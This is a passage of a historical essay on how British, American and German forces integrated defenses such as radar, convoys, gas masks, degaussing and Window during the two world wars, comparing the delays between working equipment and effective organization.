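Several forces had working radar sets for months or years before they could use them well, whereas the mid-Atlantic convoys had to wait for aircraft that could reach them. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), which compares research in four countries, German and American radar prototypes in September 1939 were better than almost all the British sets. But only Britain had an organization that could quickly turn a radar report into an attack on the approaching aircraft.

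The others lacked integration, which is a separate stage of adoption because buying a device does not integrate it. After an air force buys radar sets, several commands still have to agree on who will answer the telephone and whose orders the fighters will obey.

### From an echo to an interception

Britain's early-warning network, Chain Home, was a line of coastal radar stations. *Radar Contact!* (DeGering, 2018) describes how it worked with Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended the country against bombers. An interception took five steps.

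1. At a radar station, an operator watched for echoes on a cathode-ray tube, estimated the position, height and number of the aircraft, and reported them by telephone.
2. In the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters north of London, staff compared the reports. Neighboring stations often put the same raid in slightly different places, so the staff worked out its likeliest position and gave it a single track.
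3. Plotters at headquarters and in the operations rooms of the regional groups moved markers across large maps to show each track. The group commander chose which squadrons would meet which raid.
4. A controller in one of the group's sectors spoke to the squadron's leader by radio, giving him a course and altitude to fly and the enemy's position, height and numbers.
5. The pilots searched the last few miles of sky themselves and attacked.

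Chain Home faced the sea, so observers on the ground had to track raids once they crossed the coast. Controllers located their own fighters by taking bearings on their radio transmissions.

*The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) cites a government estimate from November 1934 that fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning to intercept bombers flying at 250 miles an hour. Defenders therefore had to detect them about 70 miles from the coast. Chain Home could reliably detect aircraft at 60 to 70 miles, and at over 100 in the best conditions, which left little time to spare. A report could reach a sector from a station in as little as four minutes, during which the bombers flew about 17 miles. If it had taken fifteen minutes, most raids would have reached the coast before the fighters had their orders.

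The American airman Claire Chennault described exercises held without such a system in the early 1930s. Defending pilots might learn at 9:15 that spotters had seen bombers at 9:00 over a point twenty miles away. When the pilots flew there and found nothing, their superiors took this as proof that fighters could not intercept modern bombers.

The filter room also kept the number of messages manageable. A British report on an exercise in 1937 estimated that a sector needed a new position every minute for each raid. Without filtering, a group that took reports from five stations would have had to pass on information five times as fast as any one station sent it. The filter room combined the reports first, so controllers received one track for each raid instead of several that disagreed.

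### Four years of practice

Part of this organization was older than radar. During the First World War, observers around London telephoned the positions of German airships to a control room every half minute. Plotters there marked the airships' paths on a map, and officers sent orders to the anti-aircraft guns. The observers could see little in fog or cloud, and by the 1930s bombers flew too fast for the old methods. In the RAF's 1934 exercises, at least half of the attacking bombers got through in daylight.

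In January 1935 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard to look for better defenses. The ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station, whether a radio "death ray" could disable aircraft. He and his assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not. But Wilkins remembered a report by Post Office engineers that passing aircraft disturbed radio signals, and the two men proposed using radio to find aircraft instead.

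Hugh Dowding, who controlled the RAF's research money, wanted a demonstration before he paid for more work. In February 1935 Watson-Watt's team set up a receiver near a BBC transmitter at Daventry and detected a bomber about eight miles away. Cortes dates this to February 1934, which must be a slip because the committee did not yet exist. Dowding then provided £12,300. By July the team was tracking aircraft at more than 30 miles, and in December the Treasury paid for five stations.

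In 1936 Dowding, who had funded the work on radar, became head of the new Fighter Command, whose pilots would depend on it. He and Tizard arranged trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, to work out how to use radar to guide fighters to bombers from the ground. The trials began that August, before Watson-Watt's first operational radar station was finished.

Tizard suggested a simple method for choosing the fighters' course. Draw a line of length d between the fighters and the bombers, and measure the angle θ between that line and the bombers' course. If the fighters fly at the same angle to the line, on the same side, the two courses meet at the top of an isosceles triangle. Each side of the triangle has length

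d ÷ (2 × cos θ).

If the aircraft are 40 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each has 40 miles to fly. At equal speeds they arrive together, and faster fighters arrive first. If the bombers turn, the controller has to start again. During one trial the station commander noticed the controller's mistake and judged a correction by eye, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that experienced controllers could do much of the work without formal calculation.

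The trials were supposed to last a few months but went on for two years, because they kept exposing problems with sorting reports, plotting tracks and assigning targets. By the end of 1936 the RAF was confident of intercepting 90 percent of daylight raids that stayed at a constant height. Real bombers would be harder to intercept, but this was good evidence that ground control worked. Fighter Command later practiced interceptions on Dutch and German airliners without telling their crews. In the summer exercises of 1939, scientists noticed that controllers often lost a raid as it passed from one section to another, so they recommended giving one officer the sole job of following it.

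Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's adviser, joined Tizard's committee and demanded more money for infrared detection and for mines that would hang in the air. Other members resigned in protest, and the Air Ministry rebuilt the committee without him. Cortes argues that involving civilians in tactics as well as equipment was central to Britain's success. The Biggin Hill trials support this, but Dowding's position probably mattered as much, because he could order squadrons to follow procedures that scientists could only recommend.

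Lynch (2019), in *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*, and Cortes both count 20 stations in September 1939, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense counts 18. By either count, Britain had gone from a first demonstration to a working national system in four years and seven months. It did so in peacetime, out of fear of war. Chain Home therefore shows that a forecast can be enough to make a government act, but it offers little evidence of how institutions behave once they are losing.

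### Radar and the Battle of Britain

Lynch admires Chain Home, Britain's radar network, but allows that the German air force might have lost the Battle of Britain in the summer and autumn of 1940 even if Britain had not had it. He thinks that without radar, more British fighters would probably have been destroyed on their runways, and more bombs would have fallen on cities. Popular accounts often go further and credit radar with winning the battle.

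German mistakes also helped the RAF. The Luftwaffe soon stopped attacking radar stations because the British repaired them quickly. In early September it shifted its attacks from the RAF's airfields to London, which gave the airfields time to recover and made the controllers' job simpler. Radar reports could be badly wrong. On August 15, inexperienced operators in the north reported about 30 aircraft when more than 100 were coming, but the fighters still found them.

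William Taylor, an American who flew fighters for both the Royal Navy and the RAF, gave a higher estimate of the system's value. He told the Hart Inquiry (1944), an investigation of the attack on Pearl Harbor, that people generally considered fighter direction the major reason for the RAF's success. He also said that, without direction from a ship, his squadron could have intercepted at most about a tenth of the bombers that came over during an earlier campaign off Norway. Taylor was well informed, but he had become a champion of fighter direction and had seen only the later part of the Battle of Britain.

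Britain's whole system of radar and ground control explains the outcome of the Battle of Britain better than radar alone, which Germany also had. Some 600 modern British fighters faced about 2,400 German aircraft, and ground control let them wait on their airfields until they had a target instead of using up fuel and pilots on patrols. Nobody can show that Britain would have lost without the system, but it clearly made a small force more effective, and the RAF had known from its own trials that it would.

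The British army had no such success with radar for its anti-aircraft guns. It developed sets that measured the distance to a bomber but had not worked out how to connect them to the guns. Crews had to improvise links during the first month of the battle, until Patrick Blackett and other scientists devised a way to turn the radar data into aiming instructions. The historian Louis Brown, whom the Office of the Secretary of Defense quotes, blames the War Office, which did not want scientists to work closely with serving officers.

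The main obstacle to night fighting was equipment. Tizard had foreseen in 1936 that good daytime defenses would drive the Germans to bomb at night, when fighters would need radar of their own. But airborne sets were not ready when the night attacks on London began in September 1940. During a November raid on Birmingham, the RAF had 100 aircraft in the air, and the Germans lost one bomber, in an accident. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for every German aircraft it shot down. Better airborne sets and new ground radar, which let a controller guide one fighter to one bomber, cut the figure to 47 sorties by the spring.

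### Hawaii before the attack

Taylor testified that US Army observers visited Fighter Command's operations rooms in the autumn of 1940 and received all the information they needed to copy them, but did not seem to convey the full importance of the British method when they returned. When he described it to officers of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, they told him that the Navy had radar or was developing it, but he could not interest them in using radar to direct fighters.

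Kenneth Bergquist, an Army fighter pilot in Hawaii, understood air defense methods that drew on British experience. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist*, he said he attended a course on them in New York in the spring of 1941. After returning in April, he submitted a report on what Hawaii needed, but he never saw it again and went back to his squadron.

During maneuvers in May, his superiors asked him to direct the fighters, and he set up a simple control center in an hour. He then started, without authority, to build a small information center in a basement at Wheeler Field. When he requested headsets, air force headquarters in Hawaii asked what right he had to set up the center. He drafted a two-page reply for his general to sign, and headquarters let him continue.

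Mobile radar sets came into use around July or August 1941. By November there were at least five around Oahu, with a maximum range of about 130 miles. The Army had also built a proper information center at Fort Shafter. Bergquist ran practice interceptions and a school for pilots, but he told the board that the center was still "not operative as an information center should be" because several things were missing.

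The fighter command and the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, disagreed about who should control the radar. The fighter command wanted to take over the stations and get them running, while the Signal Corps insisted on setting them up first and handing them over later. The Army's headquarters in Hawaii sided with the Signal Corps, which Bergquist thought delayed the work by perhaps a month. Bergquist praised Wilfred Tetley, the Signal Corps officer he worked with every day, so the quarrel was more between organizations than individuals.

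The center also lacked liaison officers from the Navy, the bombers and other organizations. Without them, the staff could not tell whether an echo came from a friendly aircraft. At a conference on November 24, Bergquist and others asked the organizations to supply these officers as soon as possible so that the center could operate around the clock, but none did before the attack. The general in charge of the bombers routinely answered that the officers "couldn't be spared."

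In an order of November 5, the Army stated that there would be an interceptor command, but it did not formally activate the command until December 17. One of the board's generals thought the order had misled the Navy into believing that the command already existed.

Shortages explain part of the delay. The generators that powered the mobile sets kept breaking down, spare tubes were scarce, and there were too few trained operators for continuous work. Staff had not yet tested the sets for blind spots, which later proved to include a wide sector to the east. But Bergquist said enough stations could have run 24 hours a day even if some had failed. Headquarters instead ordered them to operate from 4 to 7 in the morning.

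Bergquist's account calls for some caution because he was describing other people's failures after a disaster. But he also admitted that he had made nearly all his requests verbally, had never recommended longer hours for the purpose of warning rather than training, and could not remember telling the officers at the center to call him if anything happened.

### The morning of December 7

Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating the radar at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. They were supposed to shut down at 7:00, but their truck to breakfast had not arrived, so Lockard kept the radar on to let Elliott practice. At 7:02 the screen showed an echo so large that Lockard thought the equipment was faulty. According to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, the two men first plotted the aircraft at 136 miles and called the information center when the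 aircraft were at 132.

The plotters there had left at 7:00. The switchboard operator, against regulations, left his post to look for someone and found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who had served at the center only once before. Tyler had heard a radio station playing during the night and took it as a sign that American B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland, so he told Lockard not to worry.

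The Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, taken soon after the attack, shows how unprepared the center was. Tyler had been told only to be there and had little idea of his duties. No controller was present, and no fighters were standing by. Bergquist had decided on his own to put a pilot on duty each morning, because he saw no reason to run the stations if nobody would use the information.

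Lockard reached an officer by telephone, but the officer had no way to check what the aircraft were and no procedure to follow if they were hostile. Poor communication was therefore only part of the failure, although Congress later treated the radar plot as evidence of a failure of military intelligence communication, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

Lockard and Elliott tracked the aircraft from 136 miles away at 7:02 to about 20 miles at around 7:40, which implies a speed of around 180 miles an hour. Even if Tyler had judged their call correctly, the defenders would have had only about 35 minutes, since he put the call at about 7:20 and the bombing began at 7:55. That would have been enough warning for Fighter Command, whose pilots could stand ready to take off within five minutes. But the Army in Hawaii had grouped its aircraft together to guard against sabotage, and its state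 of alert ruled out a quick takeoff.

Half an hour's warning might still have got some fighters into the air and gun crews to their posts. It would probably have saved some lives and aircraft but not prevented the disaster. The Japanese destroyed or badly damaged 188 aircraft and eight battleships, according to DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana Pearl Harbor Hawaii*. Preventing more of these losses would have required changes weeks earlier, such as putting fighters on standby and staffing the information center.

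The United States was not yet at war, so commanders in Hawaii had only warnings to act on. The Army Pearl Harbor Board concluded in *Critical Period* that the senior commanders had all expected an air attack at some time, although they later testified otherwise. Bergquist also thought an attack was probable, but even he did not know how tense relations with Japan had become.

After the attack he got the missing people within a day or two and trained them in about a week. "I just had to snap my fingers," he told the board. This is strong evidence that reluctance, more than a lack of people, had held up the center. It also shows how much danger can speed up integration once people in an institution recognize it. So much got done that week partly because Bergquist and Tetley had spent the previous months building the center, practicing interceptions and training the radar crews.

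### The Philippines

American forces in the Philippines had several hours to prepare after the news from Hawaii arrived. But Japanese aircraft caught many bombers and fighters on the ground at Clark Field, north of Manila, early in the afternoon of December 8, local time. The radar station at Iba, on the coast to the west, had detected approaching aircraft, but despite the warning, Clark's fighters were not in the air in time.

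DeGering reports that seven radar sets had reached the Philippines by December but only two were working, one at Iba and another outside Manila. The company that was to operate them had arrived in August without equipment, and the Iba station had been running only since October. The delay therefore involved both resources and integration. Commanders in Hawaii could release liaison officers overnight once they recognized the danger, but nobody could install the five remaining radar sets in the Philippines that quickly. American forces there surrendered the following spring without ever having a complete warning system.

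### American ships in the Solomons

The US Navy learned to use radar against aircraft fairly quickly. After a test at sea in early 1939, the commander of the Atlantic Squadron called radar one of the most important military developments since radio. By December 1941 all the carriers had air-warning sets. The Navy encouraged crews to experiment, made one person responsible for coordinating the program, and in August 1941 authorized a room on every carrier for plotting radar reports. In February 1942 the carrier *Lexington* used radar to direct its fighters against Japanese bombers near Rabaul, and the fighters destroyed the bombers well before they reached the ships.

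Cruisers and destroyers fighting other ships at night did much worse. In August 1942, Japanese cruisers surprised an Allied force near Savo Island, in the Solomon Islands, and sank four heavy cruisers. Two American destroyers with radar were patrolling the approaches but did not detect the Japanese ships. At Tassafaronga on November 30, the Americans detected a group of Japanese destroyers on radar and fired first. They sank one, but Japanese torpedoes sank an American cruiser and badly damaged three more.

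The American fleet had more advanced radar than the Japanese and carried it on a larger share of its ships, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It still suffered significant losses in five major night battles between August and November. Poor use of radar was one cause among several. The Japanese had also trained intensively for night fighting, had excellent lookouts, and fired powerful torpedoes that American commanders did not expect. At Savo Island, using the information on board better could not have made up for the destroyers' failure to detect the enemy. Tassafaronga is better evidence of an integration problem, because the Americans had the information and still lost the exchange.

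A captain in a night battle received radar reports, radio messages and lookouts' sightings at the same time. The Navy concluded that each ship needed one place where a team could combine them into a single picture and pass it on quickly. In January 1943 it named this place the combat information center, and six months later it published a comprehensive doctrine for using it. The center did much the same job for a ship as Fighter Command's filter and operations rooms did for Britain.

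After Savo Island, the Navy took about five months to name the combat information center and eleven to issue doctrine for it. This was quick for a navy that had to change procedures, layouts and training across a fleet while fighting. It also faced a shortage of trained staff. In September 1941 it had estimated that it would need more than 10,000 radar operators and 2,000 technicians by mid-1942, and it expected to have fewer than half of them. In October 1944, the centers helped American commanders defeat a Japanese force decisively at night in Surigao Strait, but the Americans also had far more ships, so the centers were only part of the reason for the victory.

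Night fighters took longer to deploy. The Navy began developing them in April 1942, before the Solomons battles, and sent its first squadron to the islands in August 1943. Most of those sixteen months went into building radar small enough for the aircraft, testing tactics and training crews, so the delay is weak evidence of inertia. Working with a Marine squadron, the Navy squadron soon reduced the night raids that had been keeping American troops awake.

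### German air defense

Germany began the war with excellent radar but a poor system for using it. The navy had developed an air-warning set, later called Freya, and kept it secret from the Luftwaffe until July 1938. When the Luftwaffe's head, Hermann Göring, complained, the navy replied that his service could invent its own. The Luftwaffe bought some sets anyway, and the navy spent much of the war trying to obstruct the Luftwaffe's dealings with the manufacturer.

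On the second day of the war with Britain, German radar operators detected bombers approaching the port of Wilhelmshaven, but German fighters were only taking off as the bombers left. By December 18 the defenders on that coast had learned to respond in time, and only 10 of 24 British bombers got home. This local improvement took three and a half months and required neither a new device nor a reform of the whole air force.

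The national system was much slower to change. The Luftwaffe saw radar as a way to use fewer ground observers and connected it to the observers' existing communications, which were too slow and carried too little information. Each air district defended its own targets, and no filter room combined their reports. A controller might send fighters toward British bombers, then send more when observers reported aircraft noise overhead. The second group sometimes attacked the first in the dark.

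Germany's strategy helps explain the neglect. Its leaders planned to attack and did not expect to need an elaborate defense, whereas Britain had feared bombers for twenty years. By the autumn of 1940 the Luftwaffe had good reason to reconsider, because its listening units had heard British controllers guiding fighters by radio. Adolf Galland, a leading German fighter pilot, later said that British radar and fighter control had been a bitter surprise, and that "we had nothing of the kind."

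Serious British bombing began in March 1942. Two months later the Luftwaffe put one authority in charge of radar development, but it did not place warning, guns and local fighter divisions under a single headquarters until February 1944, almost four and a half years after Wilhelmshaven. The raids on Hamburg in July 1943, when the British first dropped radar-jamming foil called Window, brought new urgency. The command reform followed seven months later, which suggests that greater danger sped up change, although the raids and the reform may have been largely unrelated.

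The harm done by the delay is harder to judge. German night fighters had their most successful period in the winter of 1943–44, largely because they learned to home in on signals from the British bombers' radar. Much of that success came before the February reform, so a force could do well for a time without central control. By late 1944 German radar had almost caught up with Allied radar, but Germany no longer had enough aircraft to use it.

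The repair times in the table are measured from the first clear failure in battle. The dates when each force had a working organization are approximate, because each kept improving its system afterward.

| Force | Working sets | Working organization | Main stage that lagged | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British fighters by day | 1937 | September 1939 | None | No repair needed |
| British fighters by night | Early 1941 | Spring 1941 | Finding resources | About 7 months |
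| Hawaii | July–August 1941 | Mid-December 1941 | Integrating | About a week |
| Philippines | October 1941 | Never | Finding resources and integrating | No repair before surrender |
| American ships at night | By August 1942 | January–July 1943 | Integrating | 5–11 months |
| German national air defense | By September 1939 | February 1944 | Integrating | About 53 months |

Danger alone cannot explain why the delays differed so much. Germany was in far greater danger in 1943 than Hawaii was after the attack, but it had more to change. Hawaii's center was nearly finished and needed officers whom other commands could release in a day. The US Navy had to fit a new kind of room into its ships and train people to run it. The Luftwaffe had to take control away from districts that had run their own defenses since before the war.

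## Quick adoptions, deliberate delays and theories that explain them

The convoy dispute of 1917 and the radar report from Opana are famous because the delays led to the loss of ships and lives. When a force adopts a defense promptly, there is usually no inquiry, angry memoir or quarrel between political and military leaders, so historians have fewer sources and less reason to write about it. This creates selection bias, because the outcome of a case affects whether historians study it. Suppose that armed forces adopted 90 of 100 proven defenses promptly and 10 late, and that historians wrote about all the late ones but only one in nine of the others. Readers would find ten cases of each and might think that forces delay half the time, when the true figure is one in ten.

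Nobody has a complete list of wartime defenses, so nobody knows how common delays were. Quick adoptions don't settle that, but historians can use them to test explanations for the delays. If officers were just as conservative and departments just as jealous when adoption was quick, conservatism and jealousy explain little about the delays.

Britain adopted convoys quickly in 1939. It declared war on September 3, and the Royal Navy began regular east coast convoys on September 6 and outward Atlantic convoys on September 7. ibiblio's *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, a chapter of the British official history, reports that 5,756 ships sailed in convoy by the end of the year and that submarines sank four of them. Its summary of Allied losses lists twelve ships sunk in convoy, which is still very few. The Admiralty had prepared the system in peacetime, so it did not have to repeat the earlier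 debate over whether to use convoys.

The Admiralty had learned the main lesson of 1917 but still repeated the mistake on a short stretch of coast. To save time, it let ships sail alone between the Forth and the Tyne from the end of November, and losses there became heavy. A later chapter with the same title, also on ibiblio, reports that U-boats sank fourteen unescorted neutral ships farther north in January 1940. The navy blamed mines and swept for them in vain. It also stationed trawlers at Scapa and Aberdeen but sent them to hunt submarines, without success, while escorted Norwegian convoys passed safely through the same waters. The navy closed the gap between the Forth and the Tyne in February.

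### Gas masks, 1915 to 1916

On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, released 160 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders, breaking two French divisions. Cook writes in *Through Clouded Eyes*, a history of gas masks in the Canadian Corps, that spies, prisoners and intelligence reports had all warned of a gas attack. But the Allied generals did not know what to expect and prepared nothing. According to the Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare*, the British even knew that some German units had received respirators.

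Once the gas had arrived, the response came within hours. On April 23 British headquarters identified the gas as probably chlorine and recommended breathing through field dressings soaked in bicarbonate solution. When a second cloud came the next day, Canadian soldiers covered their mouths with urine-soaked cloth, and most of those who followed the instruction survived. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, appealed to British women to make cotton pads, and volunteers produced 30,000 in the first day and a half.

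The pads reached British troops on May 3, after two more gas attacks. They were almost useless because nothing held them in place, they dried out quickly, and frightened men soaked them too heavily to breathe through. But the army kept replacing its equipment, and each new model corrected a fault that soldiers or scientists had found in the previous one.

| Date of issue | Protection | What it added | Main weakness |
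|---|---|---|---|
| May 3, 1915 | Cotton pad | A damp chemical filter | Nothing held it in place |
| May 20, 1915 | Black Veil respirator | A pouch and string | It came loose when the wearer moved |
| To all British troops by July 6, 1915 | Hypo Helmet | A treated cloth bag over the whole head | The window clouded and cracked |
| November 1915 | P Helmet | A chemical against phosgene and a valve for breathing out | It was stifling, and wearers could hardly see |
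| Early 1916 | PH Helmet | Better protection against phosgene | Very dense gas could defeat it |
| August–December 1916 | Small box respirator | A separate filter canister | It was tiring to wear and left the skin exposed |

The British army took 75 days from the first chlorine attack to equip all its soldiers in France with a helmet that worked against moderate amounts of chlorine. It moved this quickly without accepting every idea. A Montreal inventor proposed a mask on a metal tube that the wearer would drive into the ground to breathe air from the soil. It worked in a tent full of gas, but it would have fixed soldiers to one spot while German infantry attacked, and the War Office did not reply.

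The P Helmet is the more impressive case because soldiers had it before the attack it was meant for. Germany used phosgene, a gas about eight times as deadly as chlorine, against the Russians, who warned the British. Scientists added sodium phenate to the helmet, and the army issued it a month before the first phosgene attack on British lines, on December 19. The generals had ignored a forecast of gas in April, but by autumn they had seen thousands of casualties and believed the next forecast.

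Earlier helmets filtered air through treated cloth, which could hold only a limited number of chemicals. The small box respirator used a metal canister of charcoal and chemical granules instead. The soldier breathed through a mouthpiece connected to the canister by a rubber tube, while a clip closed his nose. A canister lasted about 40 hours, and a trained man could put the mask on in under six seconds.

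Casualties again sped up production. In late April 1916, dense clouds of chlorine and phosgene at Hulluch, in France, caused 1,260 British casualties, including 338 deaths. *16th (Irish) Division Gassed, Battle of Hulluch* explains that the PH Helmet failed against the gas but the few men with small box respirators fared better, so the British accelerated production. The National Army Museum's *Box respirator introduced* dates the new mask to May 1916, while Cook dates its issue to August. Both may be right, since small numbers were in use months before most soldiers had one. Canadian troops began to receive theirs only in late November.

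Training lagged behind the equipment. A quartermaster could hand out masks in a day, but teaching frightened men to trust them took months. After the early attacks the army's adjutant-general reported that very few soldiers had been properly trained to use respirators. Some men covered their mouths but not their noses. In the December phosgene attack, most casualties were men who put their helmets on too slowly, took them off too soon or tore them off in panic. Britain set up a separate gas service in January 1916, but the Canadian Corps had no divisional gas officers until an order of May 23, thirteen months after Ypres.

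The masks did not end the danger, because mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, burned the skin of men whose lungs were safe. Cook still concludes that the British and Canadians would have lost the war without masks. He also complains that historians have ignored the masks, as we would expect from selection bias, since they mostly worked.

### Magnetic mines, 1939 to 1940

In the first months of the Second World War, mines began sinking ships off eastern England in waters the navy had swept. On September 16, 1939, an explosion damaged the *City of Paris* without piercing its hull, which confirmed that the Germans were using mines that lay on the bottom and did not need to touch a ship. By the middle of November, only one of the three deep-water channels into the Thames was open.

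British scientists knew well how magnetic mines worked. The Royal Navy had laid its own in 1918, and its final report on mine clearance, in September 1919, strongly urged experiments on ways to destroy them. Work between the wars was slow. The navy tested a clumsy magnetic sweep in July 1939, and a ship designed to explode mines was cut from the 1939 budget as "unwarranted expenditure." The cut did little harm, because such ships later performed badly.

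Opinions differ on how well prepared the navy was. According to the official history, research had gone far enough for production to start once the navy knew what fired the German mine. Charles Goodeve, a scientist and naval reserve officer who worked on the problem, recalled that the navy's scientists had no answer when war began, after years of frustration for a small team. His account appears in the Journal of the Royal Naval Scientific Service's *Albert Beaumont Wood, O.B.E., D.Sc. Memorial Number* (1965), in which the geophysicist Edward Bullard also regrets how little use the navy made of its best physicists. The two views are compatible because the navy had good physics but few devices.

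On November 23 the British recovered a complete mine that an aircraft had dropped on the mudflats at Shoeburyness. Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry took it apart at great risk. Albert Wood and his assistants then measured how strong a magnetic field was needed to set it off and how long the field had to last. Wood finished the report overnight, and Goodeve took it to the Admiralty on the first train.

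The mine responded to a change in the vertical part of the magnetic field. A steel hull distorts the earth's field, and a ship built in the northern hemisphere has its magnetic north pole pointing down. As the ship passed overhead, the change moved a needle that closed an electric circuit and set off the charge.

Degaussing cancels most of that distortion. Workers ran a cable around the hull and passed a current through it, producing a magnetic field in the opposite direction. If the ship's field at the mine has strength B and the cable's field has strength C, the mine is exposed only to B − C, and it does not fire if this is below its threshold. The cancellation does not have to be perfect. Far from a magnet, its field weakens with the cube of the distance, so the greatest distance at which a ship can fire a given mine is proportional to the cube root of the ship's magnetism. Canceling 90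 percent of the magnetism reduces that distance to

∛0.1 ≈ 0.46

of what it was. A ship that would have fired a mine 100 feet away would now have to come within about 46 feet. Close to a long hull the field weakens more gradually, which makes the benefit larger.

Another method, called wiping, needed no permanent cable. Workers moved a loop carrying a heavy current up and down the hull, which left the steel magnetized in the opposite direction for a while.

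In March 1940, the Evening Post's *"D.G." Fitting* (1940) reported that the British had perfected degaussing in about three months. Fitting a ship took between one and 20 days, but experts thought four would be enough for any ship under pressure. The National Library of New Zealand's *"De-Gaussing" Ships in New Zealand* calls the equipment an extremely cheap "gadget," but fitting a merchant fleet required a lot of shipyard capacity. At four days each, fitting 1,000 ships in three months would have needed about 45 berths working without a break, and the shipyards were already overloaded. The ibiblio chapter on 1939 compares the effort to arming the whole merchant navy, except that the navy had planned for the guns before the war and had to build the degaussing organization from nothing.

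As navy minister, Churchill described the same two stages to Parliament on February 27, 1940, as recorded in Hansard's *Navy Supplementary Estimate, 1939* (1940). The first was finding out what to do, and the second was doing it on a very large scale. He thought the second was already far advanced.

Degaussing protected ships but did not remove the mines. To clear them, two vessels each towed a long floating cable and sent pulses of current through the water between them, exploding the mines in an area of 10 acres or more. Utah Digital Newspapers reproduces a report that two tugs full of car batteries first tried this in late December 1939. The first four trawlers with the equipment started work on March 28, 1940, 126 days after the recovery of the mine. Explosions damaged these trawlers, so the navy had to strengthen the 70 others it was fitting out.

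| Period | Ships sunk by mines | Tons |
|---|---:|---:|
| September–October 1939 | 19 | 59,027 |
| November | 27 | 120,958 |
| December | 33 | 82,712 |
| January 1940 | 21 | 77,116 |
| February | 15 | 54,740 |
| March | 14 | 35,501 |
| April | 11 | 19,799 |
| May | 20 | 47,716 |

These losses include ships sunk by ordinary contact mines, and only three of the May losses were off British coasts. The decline began well before the new sweepers were ready, so the sweepers cannot explain most of it. Degaussing probably helped, but Germany was also short of magnetic mines. It had made only about 1,500 by the start of the war and laid 470 in the first three months. With a larger stock, it might have closed the Port of London before the British had a countermeasure.

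Better evidence for degaussing comes from the evacuation of Dunkirk, six months after the recovery at Shoeburyness. German aircraft mined the routes heavily, but the naval despatch in The London Gazette (1947) recorded only two British ships as definitely sunk by mines, apart from two trawlers that had probably hit moored mines. According to the despatch, the safety of degaussed ships in those waters "alone made the operation possible." It also warned that the results would have been very different if aircraft had dropped moored contact mines, since degaussing is useless against them.

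The delay before the first effective sweepers was more than 20 years if counted from the advice of 1919, about six months from the damage to the *City of Paris*, and four months from the recovery at Shoeburyness. Waiting for a specimen was reasonable for sweeping, because a sweep has to imitate the particular change that fires a mine. It was harder to justify for degaussing, because reducing a ship's magnetism would have made almost any magnetic mine less dangerous. The Engineer's *November 1945*, a look back at British work on the mines, notes that prewar studies of ships' magnetism had laid the groundwork for degaussing. The navy could probably have begun fitting ships sooner, though without the mine it could not have known how much protection they needed.

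### Window, a delay by choice

Britain had its own magnetic mine in 1939 but decided not to use it. According to Goodeve, the Admiralty feared that the enemy would recover one and copy it, and Britain, which depended on shipping, had more to lose from mines than Germany did. The Admiralty would therefore lay them only in dire necessity until it had countermeasures. British aircraft began laying them on the night of April 13, 1940, about two weeks after the new sweepers started work, although production and a shortage of suitable aircraft also affected the date. By the end of May, the mines had sunk 24 ships.

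Germany showed that the fear was sound. It used its own mine early and in small numbers, and lost the secret within three months.

The Royal Air Force faced a similar decision over Window, strips of foil-backed paper that bombers dropped to confuse German radar. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength sends back an unusually strong echo for its size. The German sets that directed guns and night fighters used waves of about 53 centimeters, so the strips were about 27 centimeters long. Averaged over all the directions in which it might lie, one such strip reflects as much as a target with an area of about

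0.15 × λ²,

where λ is the wavelength. That is about 0.04 square meters, and a bundle of 2,000 strips therefore gave an echo of some 85 square meters, roughly that of a heavy bomber. If each aircraft dropped a bundle every minute, the screens filled with bombers that did not exist.

Window, strips that bombers dropped to blind enemy radar, was ready in the spring of 1942. The air staff at first approved it, but tests showed that it would also blind the radar of British night fighters. Fighter Command wanted to wait until it had sets that were harder to confuse, and the chiefs of staff agreed. They also feared that Germany would copy the strips and renew its bombing of British cities. Churchill authorized their use in the summer of 1943, and bombers first dropped them over Hamburg on the night of July 24, about fifteen months after they were ready.

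The RAF lost 12 of the 791 bombers it sent to Hamburg, or 1.5 percent. In the preceding campaign against the Ruhr, it had lost 872 in 18,506 sorties, or 4.7 percent, and at that rate it would have lost 37. The advantage shrank quickly, with losses of 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 percent on the next three large raids on the city, for an average of 2.8 percent over all four. On August 23 the RAF lost 56 of 727 aircraft over Berlin, though that was a longer and more dangerous flight. German controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast the general position of the raid, so that pilots could look for bombers themselves.

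Arthur Harris of Bomber Command argued in his memoir *Bomber Offensive* (1947) that using Window at the beginning of 1943 would have saved hundreds of aircraft and thousands of lives. The number saved would have depended on how long the surprise lasted. If Window had reduced losses from 4.7 to 2.8 percent throughout the Ruhr campaign, it would have saved about 350 bombers, or about 75 if the Germans had adapted after a month, as they did that August.

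The British were hiding the foil for fear that Germany would copy it. This fear was partly mistaken, because German engineers had already tested the same foil in 1942. Hermann Göring had restricted work on it because he was afraid the British would learn of the idea, but they already had it too.

This does not quite prove the British chiefs of staff wrong. Even if they had known about the German tests, using Window would have given Germany a reason to use its own version. The right choice depended on which side would lose more once both were dropping foil. In the spring of 1942 the Luftwaffe was still raiding English cities and Bomber Command was fairly small, so waiting was sensible. By the spring of 1943 the RAF was flying about 4,000 sorties a month against the Ruhr alone, while few German bombers were reaching Britain. Waiting now left many more British bombers exposed to German radar,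 while protecting Britain from a much smaller threat. When German bombers returned in strength early in 1944, dropping foil, British night fighters had better radar and the raids achieved little.

Window was therefore a reasoned delay that probably continued for several months after the reasons for it had weakened.

### Three theories of military change

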